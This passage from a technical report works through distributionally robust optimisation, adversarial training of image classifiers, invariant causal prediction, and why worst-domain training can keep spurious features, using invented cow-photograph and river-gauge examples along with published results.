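The right-hand side is average loss plus a penalty on large weights. Practitioners have long added such penalties to stop models from overfitting, a practice called regularisation, and Kuhn and colleagues cite this equivalence as one explanation of why it works so well. If the adversary may instead shift every coordinate at once and only the largest shift counts towards its limit, the penalty becomes $r\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights multiplied by $r$. The identity also shows that the worst case consists of a handful of absurdly distant inputs. No such formula exists for neural networks, and their worst case is hard to compute.

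### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the same objective with a different rule for moving data. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give the general formula. If moving an example $z=(x,y)$ to $\tilde z$ costs $c(z,\tilde z)$ and the average cost may not exceed $r$, the worst-case loss is

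$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\tilde z}\big(\ell(\tilde z)-\lambda\,c(z,\tilde z)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ scales the penalty for moving an example, and the adversary moves each example only as far as the extra loss justifies the penalty. Now suppose moves within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input carry no penalty, while longer moves or changes of label carry an infinite one. Any positive $\lambda$ now gives the same penalties, so we can make $\lambda r$ as small as we like, and the expression reduces to the objective of Mądry and colleagues, with an inner maximum over all changes of size up to $\varepsilon$. The limit applies to every example separately, so the adversary can't move most pictures less in order to move a few further.

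For a linear classifier the inner maximum has a closed form. If each coordinate may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the most harmful change moves coordinate $j$ by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $y w_j$, and the margin drops by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. With a decreasing loss $\phi$ of the margin, training becomes

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi\big(y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)\big].$$

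This is the same interval calculation as in robust linear programming, except that the penalty is now inside the loss, so it has little effect on examples the model already gets right by a wide margin. The calculation also shows why changes too small to see can matter so much. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each has a weight of 0.01 and may change by 8 steps on the usual scale of 255, the margin can fall by 0.96.

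For a neural network, the inner maximisation has no closed-form solution, so the inner step searches for a bad input. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\ell)$, which finds the exact worst input for a linear model but is often a poor approximation for a network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each, returns to the nearest permitted input. The outer step trains the network as usual on the inputs found. A theorem by Danskin justifies using the gradient at the worst input, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and adversarial training has neither. Mądry and colleagues rely on their observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

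They also checked how well the search works by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and found many different maxima with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The similar losses are decent evidence for this, but they can't rule out an isolated, higher maximum that PGD misses. A network's accuracy under any given attack is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

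On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unmodified test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. When attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class, although ordinary training turned them into accurate classifiers. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size used in training.

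Results have improved since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the entries of RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. The best entry for CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8 steps has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an accuracy of 93.6% on unmodified pictures. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024), which described this network, reported 78.21% against PGD with 50 iterations, so the choice of attack alone accounts for about three points. The 98 models in this category date from 2018 to 2024 and have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%.

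Bunzel also estimates that the robust models for this task are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unmodified pictures than ordinary models with a matching architecture. The figure is approximate because more than half of the matches use a related architecture instead of the same one, and because the ordinary accuracies come from other projects with their own training recipes. With exact matches only, the gap is 7.9 points.

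### When divergence-based DRO returns the ordinary classifier

Reweighting has a different problem in classification. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, published at a conference in 2018) that DRO over an $f$-divergence ball can return the classifier that is best on the training distribution.

Their basic result concerns the loss that only counts errors. An adversary who can only reweight examples will move weight from the correct answers to the wrong ones. The worst-case error then depends only on the share of wrong answers, so a classifier with a lower ordinary error also has a lower worst-case error, until the worst case reaches 100%. For example, if weights may double, an error of $e$ becomes $2e$ (or 100%, if $2e$ is larger). Minimising the worst-case error therefore selects the same classifiers as minimising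 the average error.

Practitioners train on smoother losses, for which Hu and colleagues give two results. The first assumes unlimited data, a model class that contains every function, a differentiable $f$ and a standard loss such as logistic, hinge or cross-entropy. Under these conditions, the DRO solution predicts the most probable label under the training distribution for every input to which the adversary still gives weight. The second result holds for finite data and any gradient-trained model that outputs a single number. It shows that any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises bad mistakes more heavily.

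Even with that last result, DRO doesn't always return the same model as ERM with the original loss, because a limited model trained on a steeper loss can end up with a different decision boundary. But the model still fits the training distribution, and the steeper loss makes it more sensitive to outliers. In regression, where training and evaluation use the same loss, the steeper loss may make the model more robust.

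Their experiments used linear models and KL balls on eight datasets, with twelve comparisons in all. DRO had a higher average test error than ERM in every comparison, by between 0.1 and 10.5 points. Since the two kinds of error rise together, its worst-case error was higher as well, so DRO lost to ERM on the very thing it was supposed to minimise. (Measured by the training loss, DRO did win.)

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to set the weight of each example independently. They instead let only the proportions of user-defined categories change, an early version of optimising for the worst case over named groups. On a letter-recognition dataset, this reduced the error under the worst permitted mix of classes from 36.6% for ERM to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

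### Why the radius doesn't solve the problem of spurious features

In the invented cow photographs from the start of this report, the background rule misclassifies 15% of the pooled pictures and the shape rule 18%. On the coast, where most cows stand on sand, the background rule would misclassify 90%. We want a set of distributions over which the shape rule has the lower worst-case error.

In a small divergence ball where weights may at most double, the background is right for at least 70% of the pictures in every distribution. The worst-case error is 30% for the background rule and 36% for the shape rule, so the worst case gives no reason to drop the background.

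To include the coast, the ball must let weights grow by a factor of 6, because the share of pictures with a misleading background has to rise from 15% to 90%. But a ball of that size also contains a distribution made up entirely of the blurred and oddly angled pictures that the shape rule gets wrong, so the worst-case error is 90% for the background rule and 100% for the shape rule. If the ball grows a little more, both rules reach 100%, and no radius favours the shape rule. With a smooth loss and a limited model, the outcome can be better because cows on sand get extra weight, but blurred and mislabelled pictures get extra weight too.

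A Wasserstein ball has the same problem for a different reason. Suppose that two numbers describe each picture, leaving aside pictures with misleading shapes. Shape is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and background is $+5$ for green and $-5$ for beige because it fills many more pixels. Within a small ball of radius 0.5, an adversary can push the shape to its midpoint in half of the pictures, but the background in only a tenth of them. The small ball therefore penalises reliance on shape more than reliance on background. To reach the coast, the adversary has to flip the background in 75% of the pictures, which moves each of them by 10, an average of 7.5 over all pictures. Flipping the shape in every picture moves them by an average of only 2. Any ball large enough to contain the coast therefore also contains a world in which every cow looks like a camel, and no classifier can handle both.

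A distance-based set penalises reliance on features that a small change can alter. Adversarial training therefore helps when the spurious feature is a faint texture, but not when it is large and conspicuous, like a meadow. An analyst could fix the meadow example by defining a distance that is zero for changes of background and infinite for changes of shape, but this requires already knowing which feature is spurious.

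### Better sets in 2026

One recent approach lets the adversary both move examples and reweight them, which gives extra weight to the most damaging altered inputs. Birrell and Shen prove that, for this combination and for moving alone, the worst case calculated from a sample is close to the worst case for the underlying distribution. For moving alone, the probability that the error in one direction exceeds a term for model complexity by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2/\beta^2}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ the largest possible loss. With 10,000 examples, losses up to 1 and $t=0.02$, this is about 0.03%. The guarantee covers how accurately a sample reproduces the worst case for a given ball, but not whether future data will fall inside that ball.

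Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, want the set to include distributions with new inputs, as a Wasserstein ball does, but only realistic ones. Their set consists of the distributions that a generative model, such as a diffusion model, can produce while its error in reconstructing the training data stays below a limit. This keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ bounded, whereas a standard KL ball bounds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$. With the order reversed, $Q$ can put weight on inputs that $P$ lacks, but it can't drop what $P$ contains. Training alternates between adjusting the generator, within the error limit, so that its samples cause more loss and improving the predictor on those samples.

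The method was tested on forecasting from hourly electricity data. The training data came from California in 2023 and 2024, and the 14 test sets came from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

| Method | Average squared error | Squared error on the worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
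| Ordinary training with extra generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Generative set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The generative set did best on all 14 test sets. Part of the gain may come from the generator rather than from optimising for the worst case, since adding generated data to ordinary training gave a lower average error than either standard form of DRO. The results also suggest that a test set's distance from the training data is a poor guide to its difficulty. Queensland in 2021 was the furthest in Wasserstein distance (0.31), but the new method's error there was 0.0186, compared with 0.0509 for Queensland in 2023, which was closer (0.20).

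The experiment had no planted spurious feature, so it can't show whether such a set would remove one. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a generator fitted to photographs of cows on grass has to keep reconstructing cows on grass, and the limit on its error treats changes to the background the same as changes to the cow's shape, even though only the background should be allowed to change.

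## 2016 to 2018: causal prediction from several domains

A causal model of the cow photographs can distinguish a change of background from a change of shape because the analyst states which mechanisms may change. The assumption that the other mechanisms stay fixed goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in the 1940s. Economists call it autonomy, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls it modularity.

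If nobody interferes with the target itself, its distribution given all its direct causes is the same in every domain. Bühlmann (2018) writes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that Haavelmo already understood this, but that inferring causes from invariance is recent. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced that inference in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which appeared in a journal in 2016.

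An invented example will serve for the whole section. We want to predict a river's level $Y$ from recent rainfall $X$ and the reading $Z$ of a cheap gauge, all expressed as deviations from their averages. Rain raises the river, and the river moves the gauge:

$$Y=X+\varepsilon,\qquad Z=Y+\eta.$$

The errors $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent, and each has variance 1. The valleys differ only in the variance of their rainfall, which is 1 in a dry valley and 3 in a stormy one.

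### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) regresses the target on every subset of the features, including the empty one, and tests whether the coefficients and the residuals (the prediction errors) agree across domains. One version of the test fits the regression on all domains but one and checks whether its errors on the remaining domain are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between domains. ICP returns the features that appear in every subset that passes the test.

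With unlimited data, the two valleys give these results:

| Features used | Best rule, dry valley | Squared error | Best rule, stormy valley | Squared error | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Rainfall | $X$ | 1 | $X$ | 1 | Yes |
| Gauge | $0.67Z$ | 0.67 | $0.80Z$ | 0.80 | No |
| Both | $0.5X+0.5Z$ | 0.5 | $0.5X+0.5Z$ | 0.5 | Yes |

The subset with both features passes because nothing disturbed the gauge in either valley. Rainfall is the only feature in both accepted subsets, so ICP returns it.

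If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes, $\hat S$ the set that ICP returns, and each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because the intersection can't contain anything outside $S^*$ if the test accepts $S^*$. The intersection can therefore include a false cause only when the test rejects $S^*$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee depends only on this one test, so it doesn't weaken as the number of subsets grows.

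ICP doesn't require the analyst to know which variables changed between domains, but it assumes that no domain involves an intervention on the target, and that the target's noise has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the causes. The split into domains also can't depend on the target or its effects, so comparing flood days with ordinary days would be a mistake. Peters and colleagues argue that nonlinear relations or hidden variables will tend to make the test reject every subset, in which case ICP yields no causal conclusion.

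### Why it returns too few causes

The guarantee is only against false causes, and an empty answer satisfies it. Suppose that rainfall had varied equally in both valleys and only the gauges had differed in quality. The river's level would then have the same variance in both, the empty subset would pass, and ICP would return nothing. Two nearly identical causes, such as rainfall at neighbouring stations, can also cancel each other out in a finite sample, because a subset with either of them passes. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can find all the causes in a linear Gaussian model if, for each feature, some domain changes that feature alone. (For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right feature is enough.)

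Searching every subset of features also takes a lot of computation, since ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the number of causes or first using an ordinary regression to discard most features. The second option is safe only if the regression keeps the true causes.

One application of invariant causal prediction (ICP) was to find which attributes of 4,739 American pupils influence whether they later get a bachelor's degree. Pupils who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college formed one domain, and the rest formed the other. ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of attributes. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree had a clear effect across all the accepted subsets. Both are plausible causes, but nobody knows the true causes.

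Peters and colleagues also tested ICP on yeast, where gene-deletion experiments gave an approximate check on its predictions. The data covered the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They kept some of the deletion strains out of training and counted a predicted pair as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target gene's activity into the extreme 1% at either end of its normal range. Of the eight pairs ICP named that could be checked, six were correct, while random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. No competing method had more than two correct pairs in its top eight.

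This precision is good, but it comes from a small sample and depended on the settings. With a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit, 9 of 21 pairs were correct. Eight pairs is also very few if 9.2% of all pairs show an effect, which would be several hundred thousand pairs, although many of these effects must be indirect and ICP looks only for direct causes.

### Choosing features for prediction

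This caution suits a biologist deciding which experiment to run, but it can make a forecast much less accurate. If all domains are identical, ICP returns no features and the forecast is just the average. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) therefore run similar tests but choose the accepted subset with the lowest validation error. In the river example, that subset contains both rainfall and the gauge.

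That halves the squared error as long as the gauge works. But the method can drop a feature only if its relation to the target shifted during training, and no gauge failed in either valley. In simulations with three causal and three non-causal features, the method matched a regression on the true causes once it had more than five training domains. On a real dataset about schools, it did no better than pooling, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues attributed this to how little the domains differed.

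In 2024 Jianqing Fan and colleagues replaced the series of tests with a single objective. Their method, environment-invariant linear least squares (EILLS), adds a penalty to the pooled squared error. For each feature the model uses, the penalty measures how strongly the prediction errors vary with that feature in each domain. Suppose we add a third valley, where the gauge's error has variance 4. The errors of the rule $0.5X+0.5Z$ have a covariance of $-1.5$ with the gauge reading there, so the rule incurs a penalty. The rule $X$ incurs none, because its errors vary only with a feature it doesn't use. Without the third valley, EILLS would use both $X$ and the gauge.

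The method needs only the average of the target given its causes to stay the same across domains, whereas ICP needs the whole distribution to stay the same. Jia and Bradic (2026), in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, say it identifies the right features under weaker conditions and makes better use of data from few domains. They extend it to cases where many outcomes are missing, such as when rainfall and gauge readings are recorded every day but surveyors measured the true level on only a few days.

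A separate model for each domain fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. Treating these estimates as true outcomes would carry their errors into the result, so Jia and Bradic compare the two where both exist and correct the objective for the difference. Their error bounds depend on the share of missing outcomes and the bias of the estimates. In tests that included data on bicycle rentals, the method lowered prediction error even with biased estimates, as long as the bias was moderate.

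### The causal predictor as a minimax choice

So far the case for using only direct causes has rested on finding what holds in the observed domains. A second argument connects it to Wald's rule. Let $\mathcal F$ contain every domain, observed or not, in which the target's own equation and noise are unchanged. The features may otherwise have any distribution. The worst-case risk of a linear rule with coefficients $b$ is

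$$R_{\mathcal F}(b)=\sup_{e\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[(Y^e-b^\top X^e)^2\big],$$

where $X^e$ now stands for all the features in domain $e$. Bühlmann states that the causal coefficients minimise it, which means zero for every feature that isn't a direct cause.

We can see why in the river example. Take any rule $aX+bZ$ and a domain where the gauge has broken and shows random numbers with variance $v$. The risk is

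$$(1-a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+1+b^2v.$$

An adversary who controls $v$ can make the loss arbitrarily large for any rule that puts nonzero weight on the gauge, and can use extreme rainfall to do the same to any rule with $a \neq 1$. Only the rule $X$ has a bounded worst-case loss, which is 1.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give a more general proof, which also covers nonlinear rules and doesn't need extreme values. For any domain in $\mathcal F$, they construct another that keeps the causes and the target as they are but draws the other features independently of them. The new domain is also in $\mathcal F$ because the target still depends on its causes in the same way. The other features are now noise, so no rule has lower risk there than predicting the expected target given the causes. That causal rule has the same risk in both domains, so every other rule's worst-case risk is at least as high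 as the causal rule's. In the dry valley, disconnecting the gauge while keeping the usual spread of its readings raises the squared error of $0.5X+0.5Z$ from 0.5 to 2, while the error of $X$ stays at 1.

### What the result requires

The theorem holds for any subset of features, causal or not, provided that the uncertainty set consists of every distribution in which the target's conditional distribution given that subset stays the same. If the subset is rainfall and the gauge together, the minimax rule is $0.5X+0.5Z$. The only role of causal theory is to give a reason to expect that the direct causes, and not the gauge, will keep their relation to the target when conditions change.

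The interventions also have to be unlimited. Suppose that the gauge always follows the river and that its error never has a variance above 4. The minimax rule is then $0.8X+0.2Z$, with a worst-case squared error of 0.8, so ignoring the gauge is no longer optimal. As the limit rises, the weight on the gauge shrinks towards zero. (Anchor regression, a method for linear models, protects against shifts up to a chosen size, as Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, explain.)

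In *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021), Singh, Joshi and colleagues object that unbounded shifts are unlikely in practice and that preparing for them makes models too conservative. The objection is right where gauges are reliable, since using rainfall alone doubles the squared error. But the causal rule can also have lower error on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a case where the non-causal feature is the target times a factor, plus noise, and the factor varies between domains. If the factor averages zero, the causal rule's average error in new domains is never higher than that of pooled regression. If its average is not zero, the causal rule is certain to have lower average error only when the factor varies enough.

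The other main condition is that the mechanism producing $Y$ stays the same in the test domain. If someone builds a dam that halves the effect of rain, so that $Y=0.5X+\varepsilon$, the squared error of the causal rule in the stormy valley rises from 1 to 1.75. The rule that also uses the gauge has an error of 0.69, because the gauge registers the lower level. Training data can't rule out such a change. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call the assumption that the invariance extends to the test domain strong and untestable, and believe that no nontrivial guarantee for unseen domains is possible without a similar assumption.

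Under hidden confounding, where an unmeasured variable affects both a cause and the target, the best regression on the causes differs from the causal rule. Suppose an onshore wind $H$ brings rain and also pushes seawater up a river, so that rainfall is $X=H+\nu$ and the river level is $Y=X+H+\varepsilon$, where $H$, $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance 1. Regressing the level on rainfall gives a coefficient of 1.5. If the variance of $\nu$ rises to 3, the coefficient falls to 1.25, so the regression isn't invariant even though rainfall's effect on the level hasn't changed.

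The causal coefficient of 1 is still the minimax choice against unlimited changes to $\nu$, but in the first of these domains its squared error is 2, compared with 1.5 for the regression. Peters and colleagues adapt ICP to such cases by looking for coefficients that give $Y-bX$ the same distribution in every domain. The guarantee against false causes still holds if the domains don't differ in $H$, but ordinary regression no longer finds the coefficients, and the time needed for a brute-force search grows exponentially with the number of features. Yang and colleagues allow confounding by hidden variables that link the target's noise to other features, as long as the noise is independent of the causal prediction.

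Invariance is therefore a worst-case claim over a larger set of domains than those observed. If the set contains only the two valleys, the minimax rule uses the gauge and has a squared error of 0.5. If it contains every valley where rain affects the river in the same way, the minimax rule ignores the gauge and has an error of 1. The data can't show which set is right, because both rules are invariant in both valleys. An analyst who drops the gauge does so because they believe gauges can fail in ways that the river's response to rain can't.

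## 2019: why worst-case training over observed domains can keep spurious features

In the river example, one rule that used the gauge was the best rule in both valleys, so the data gave no reason to drop the gauge. Sometimes the best use of the gauge differs between training domains, which is evidence against relying on it. Arjovsky and colleagues argue in Section 2 of their 2019 paper that minimising the worst loss over the training domains does not make use of this evidence. They support the argument with a small example and a proposition.

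### An effect that predicts better than the cause

The example has a cause $X_1$, a target $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_2,\qquad X_2=Y+N_3.$$

The three noise terms are independent with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_2$ have variance $s$, and $N_3$ has variance 1. The two training domains have $s=10$ and $s=20$. This is the river example again, with rain as $X_1$ and the gauge as $X_2$, except that the variance of the river's own noise now also differs between domains.

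If we fit a separate regression in each domain, we get these rules:

| Features used | Best rule at $s=10$ | Best rule at $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| $X_2$ | $0.952X_2$ | $0.976X_2$ |
| Both | $0.091X_1+0.909X_2$ | $0.048X_1+0.952X_2$ |

The best weights when using both features are $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$. The effect, $X_2$, gets most of the weight because it differs from the target by noise with a variance of only 1, while the cause, $X_1$, differs by noise with variance $s$. But only the rule based on $X_1$ alone is the same in both domains.

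Arjovsky and colleagues want a rule that also works in unobserved domains, including one where an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million. As with the broken gauge, only the causal rule, which uses $X_1$ as its prediction of $Y$, has a bounded worst-case loss over such domains, provided the noise in $Y$ has bounded variance.

Two other existing methods also fail here. Invariant causal prediction rejects even the right answer, because the causal rule's errors have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Domain adaptation looks for features that have the same distribution everywhere, which excludes $X_1$ because its variance changes. An appendix to the paper shows how badly this requirement can go wrong when half of the cases are positive in one domain and 90% in another. A classifier that must call half of the cases positive in both can be right at most 60% of the time in the second. (The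 appendix prints 20%, but half of the cases can be correct positives and another 10% correct negatives.)

### Proposition 2

The robust objective in the paper is

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\big(R_e(f)-r_e\big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training domains and $r_e$ a baseline for domain $e$. With all baselines at zero, this is the largest risk in any training domain. A higher baseline makes allowance for a domain that is hard for every model.

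Under two technical conditions, the minimiser of this objective is a stationary point of a sum of the domains' risks with nonnegative weights, $\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)$ (Proposition 2). The gradient of this sum is zero there, so gradient-based training on data with those weights could also stop at that point.

The proof introduces a number $M$ that bounds every domain's risk above its baseline, and makes it as small as possible:

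$$\min_{f,M}\ M\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_e(f)-r_e\le M\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

The Lagrangian adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda_e\ge0$:

$$L(f,M,\lambda)=M+\sum_e\lambda_e\big(R_e(f)-r_e-M\big).$$

The technical conditions are that the risks are differentiable and that the constraints satisfy a "qualification" condition, which excludes some degenerate cases. Multipliers then exist for which the derivatives of $L$ vanish at the solution. The derivative with respect to $M$ gives $\sum_e\lambda_e=1$, so the multipliers are proper weights. The derivative with respect to the model gives

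$$\sum_e\lambda_e\nabla R_e(f)=0,$$

which is the proposition. The baselines are constants, so they drop out of the gradient and matter only through the weights. A domain whose risk is further below its bound than the worst one gets a weight of zero.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove the same result without the qualification condition, using a geometric argument. If no weighted average of the domains' risk gradients is zero at a given model, some small change to the model lowers the risk in every domain. That change also lowers the maximum risk, so the model can't be a robust solution.

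### What robust training does in the example

The proposition alone doesn't show that spurious features survive, since some weighted sum might favour the causal rule. We have to check the example. The prediction error of the rule $a_1X_1+a_2X_2$ is

$$(1-a_1-a_2)N_1+(1-a_2)N_2-a_2N_3,$$

so its risk is

$$R_s(a_1,a_2)=s\big[(1-a_1-a_2)^2+(1-a_2)^2\big]+a_2^2.$$

Arjovsky and colleagues give the regression coefficients but not the robust solutions. The remaining figures for this example are new calculations from their equations.

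The bracket is never negative, so no rule has a lower risk at $s=20$ than at $s=10$. With zero baselines, robust training is therefore the same as training on the second domain alone. It gives the weights $(1/21,\,20/21)$, with a worst risk of $20/21$, or about 0.95. Pooling the two domains equally is the same as training at $s=15$ and gives $(1/16,\,15/16)$. If each baseline is the variance of $Y$, which is $2s$, the first domain determines the solution, which is $(1/11,\,10/11)$. Using the lowest risk achievable in each domain as its baseline turns the objective into Savage's minimax regret.

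We can see what happens when the effect changes by adding a test domain at $s=10$ where $X_2=-Y+N_3$, as if someone had installed the gauge upside down.

| Rule | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Risk at $s=10$ | Risk at $s=20$ | Risk with $X_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, zero baselines | 0.048, 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 75.3 |
| Equal pooling | 0.063, 0.938 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 73.6 |
| Robust, baselines equal to the variance of $Y$ | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 70.3 |
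| Robust, baselines equal to the best achievable risk | 0.066, 0.934 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 73.2 |
| Causal rule | 1, 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Always predict zero | 0, 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

All the trained rules rely on $X_2$, and in the reversed domain they do much worse than predicting zero every time. Changing the baselines would not help, because starting from the causal rule and moving a little weight onto $X_2$ lowers the risk in both training domains, and therefore the maximum, whatever the baselines are. Any weighting of the two domains gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952. IRM can reject these rules because it checks whether the same final rule is best in each domain, which the robust objective does not do.

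In the table, the causal rule's risk is about 11 times that of the robust rule in the first training domain and 21 times in the second.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call worst-domain training "risk interpolation". No blend of domains has a higher risk than the worst single domain, so the robust rule in the example has a risk of at most 0.95 on any blend of the two. But $X_2$ follows $Y$ in both domains and therefore in every blend, so no blend matches the reversed domain.

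Krueger and colleagues define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data or domains, which here means outside the set of mixtures. Each training domain adds at most one direction in which the mixtures can vary, however many features the data have. New domains can differ from the old ones in many ways, so they may often lie outside this set. In an experiment on coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label reverses at test time, worst-domain training reached 22.3% test accuracy and ERM reached 17.1%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

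Arjovsky and colleagues claim that robust learning interpolates between training domains while IRM extrapolates. In their example, they write, robust learning gives predictors that work well for noise levels between 10 and 20, while IRM's work well for all noise levels. The risk formula doesn't support this if only the noise level changes. The robust rule has a lower risk than the causal rule whenever $s$ is above about 0.91. At $s=1000$ the risks are about 3.2 and 1000, respectively. The causal rule has a lower risk at very low noise, with 0.1 against 0.91 at $s=0.1$. Its large advantage comes from domains where the mechanism behind $X_2$ changes, and the two training domains contain no such change. The claim therefore depends on which mechanisms the analyst expects to stay fixed.

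### Data rebalancing and the choice of baselines

Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. A model that locally minimises any weighted average of the domain risks also locally solves the robust problem whose baselines are the model's own risks in each domain. Otherwise, some nearby model would have a lower risk in every domain and hence a lower weighted average. For convex losses, such as squared error with a linear model, worst-case training with baselines and average-case training with weights therefore have the same set of solutions. Raising a domain's weight has the same effect as lowering its baseline.

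Robust training is still useful despite this equivalence, because nobody knows the right weights beforehand and the algorithm finds them. A typical algorithm trains for a while on the weighted data, measures how far each domain's loss exceeds its baseline, and shifts weight towards the domains with the largest excess. In the simplest version, each round adds another copy of the worst domain's examples to the training set.

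Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for these the equivalence is looser. Słowik and Bottou give two loss functions of a single parameter $w$,

$$C_1(w)=\tanh(1+w)+\epsilon w^2,\qquad C_2(w)=\tanh(1-w)+\epsilon w^2,$$

with a tiny positive $\epsilon$. Near $w=0$, the first rises with $w$ and the second falls, so their maximum is smallest at zero. But their average has a local maximum there. Training on the average would move away from the robust solution and make one loss larger in exchange for a bigger reduction in the other. Słowik and Bottou suspect that this rarely matters for large networks, whose losses tend to be nearly flat apart from a few directions in which they curve upwards. They add that the point needs more evidence.

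The result then depends heavily on the choice of baselines. Equal baselines make sense if the domains are about equally hard. If one domain's data come from bad cameras, its loss will be high for any model and will dominate the maximum. Training then trades large losses of accuracy in the other domains for small gains in that one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2015 using the variance of the target in each domain as its baseline, which maximises the smallest amount of variance the model explains in any domain. Słowik and Bottou prefer to set each domain's baseline to the lowest risk a model can reach when trained for that domain alone, so that the robust model does almost as well in every domain as a specialised one.

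That choice lets the developer check whether robust training could be enough, because no shared model can beat the best specialised model of the same kind. Deciding what performance is acceptable isn't a mathematical question, but if the specialised models fall short of that standard for some group of people, robust training can't fix the problem, and the developer needs better data or a different model.

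In one of their examples, a majority and a minority group need different linear boundaries. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while robust training got 83% and 82%. Their earlier paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), describes this as a rise in average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%, an average that counts the two groups equally. If the majority made up 90% of the population, accuracy per person would fall from 93.1% to 82.9%. Whether the change is an improvement therefore depends on how much each group should count, which the weights and baselines were supposed to settle.

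The stationary-point result extends to infinite sets of distributions if the distributions don't spread their probability out without limit and the loss is smooth enough. This covers adversarial training, and it implies that some distribution of images exists on which ordinary training could stop at an adversarially robust network. That distribution depends on which changes the adversary may make, so the result doesn't show that collecting better images would be enough. If the permitted changes are too small, other changes that people can't see will still fool the network. If they are too large, some will also confuse a person, and these can dominate training. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO "merely displaces" the problem into the choice of permitted changes and baselines.

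### How far the argument reaches

Arjovsky and colleagues' claim that robust learning and ERM "would never discover the desired invariance" is true of their two training domains, but not of every pair. If we train on the ordinary and reversed domains, both at $s=10$, relying on $X_2$ helps in one and hurts in the other. Robust training with zero baselines then returns exactly the causal rule, with a risk of 10 in both domains, and so does equal pooling. A stationary point of a weighted sum can therefore be causal. The original example fails because $X_2$ helps in every training domain, so no weighting of those domains can penalise relying on it.

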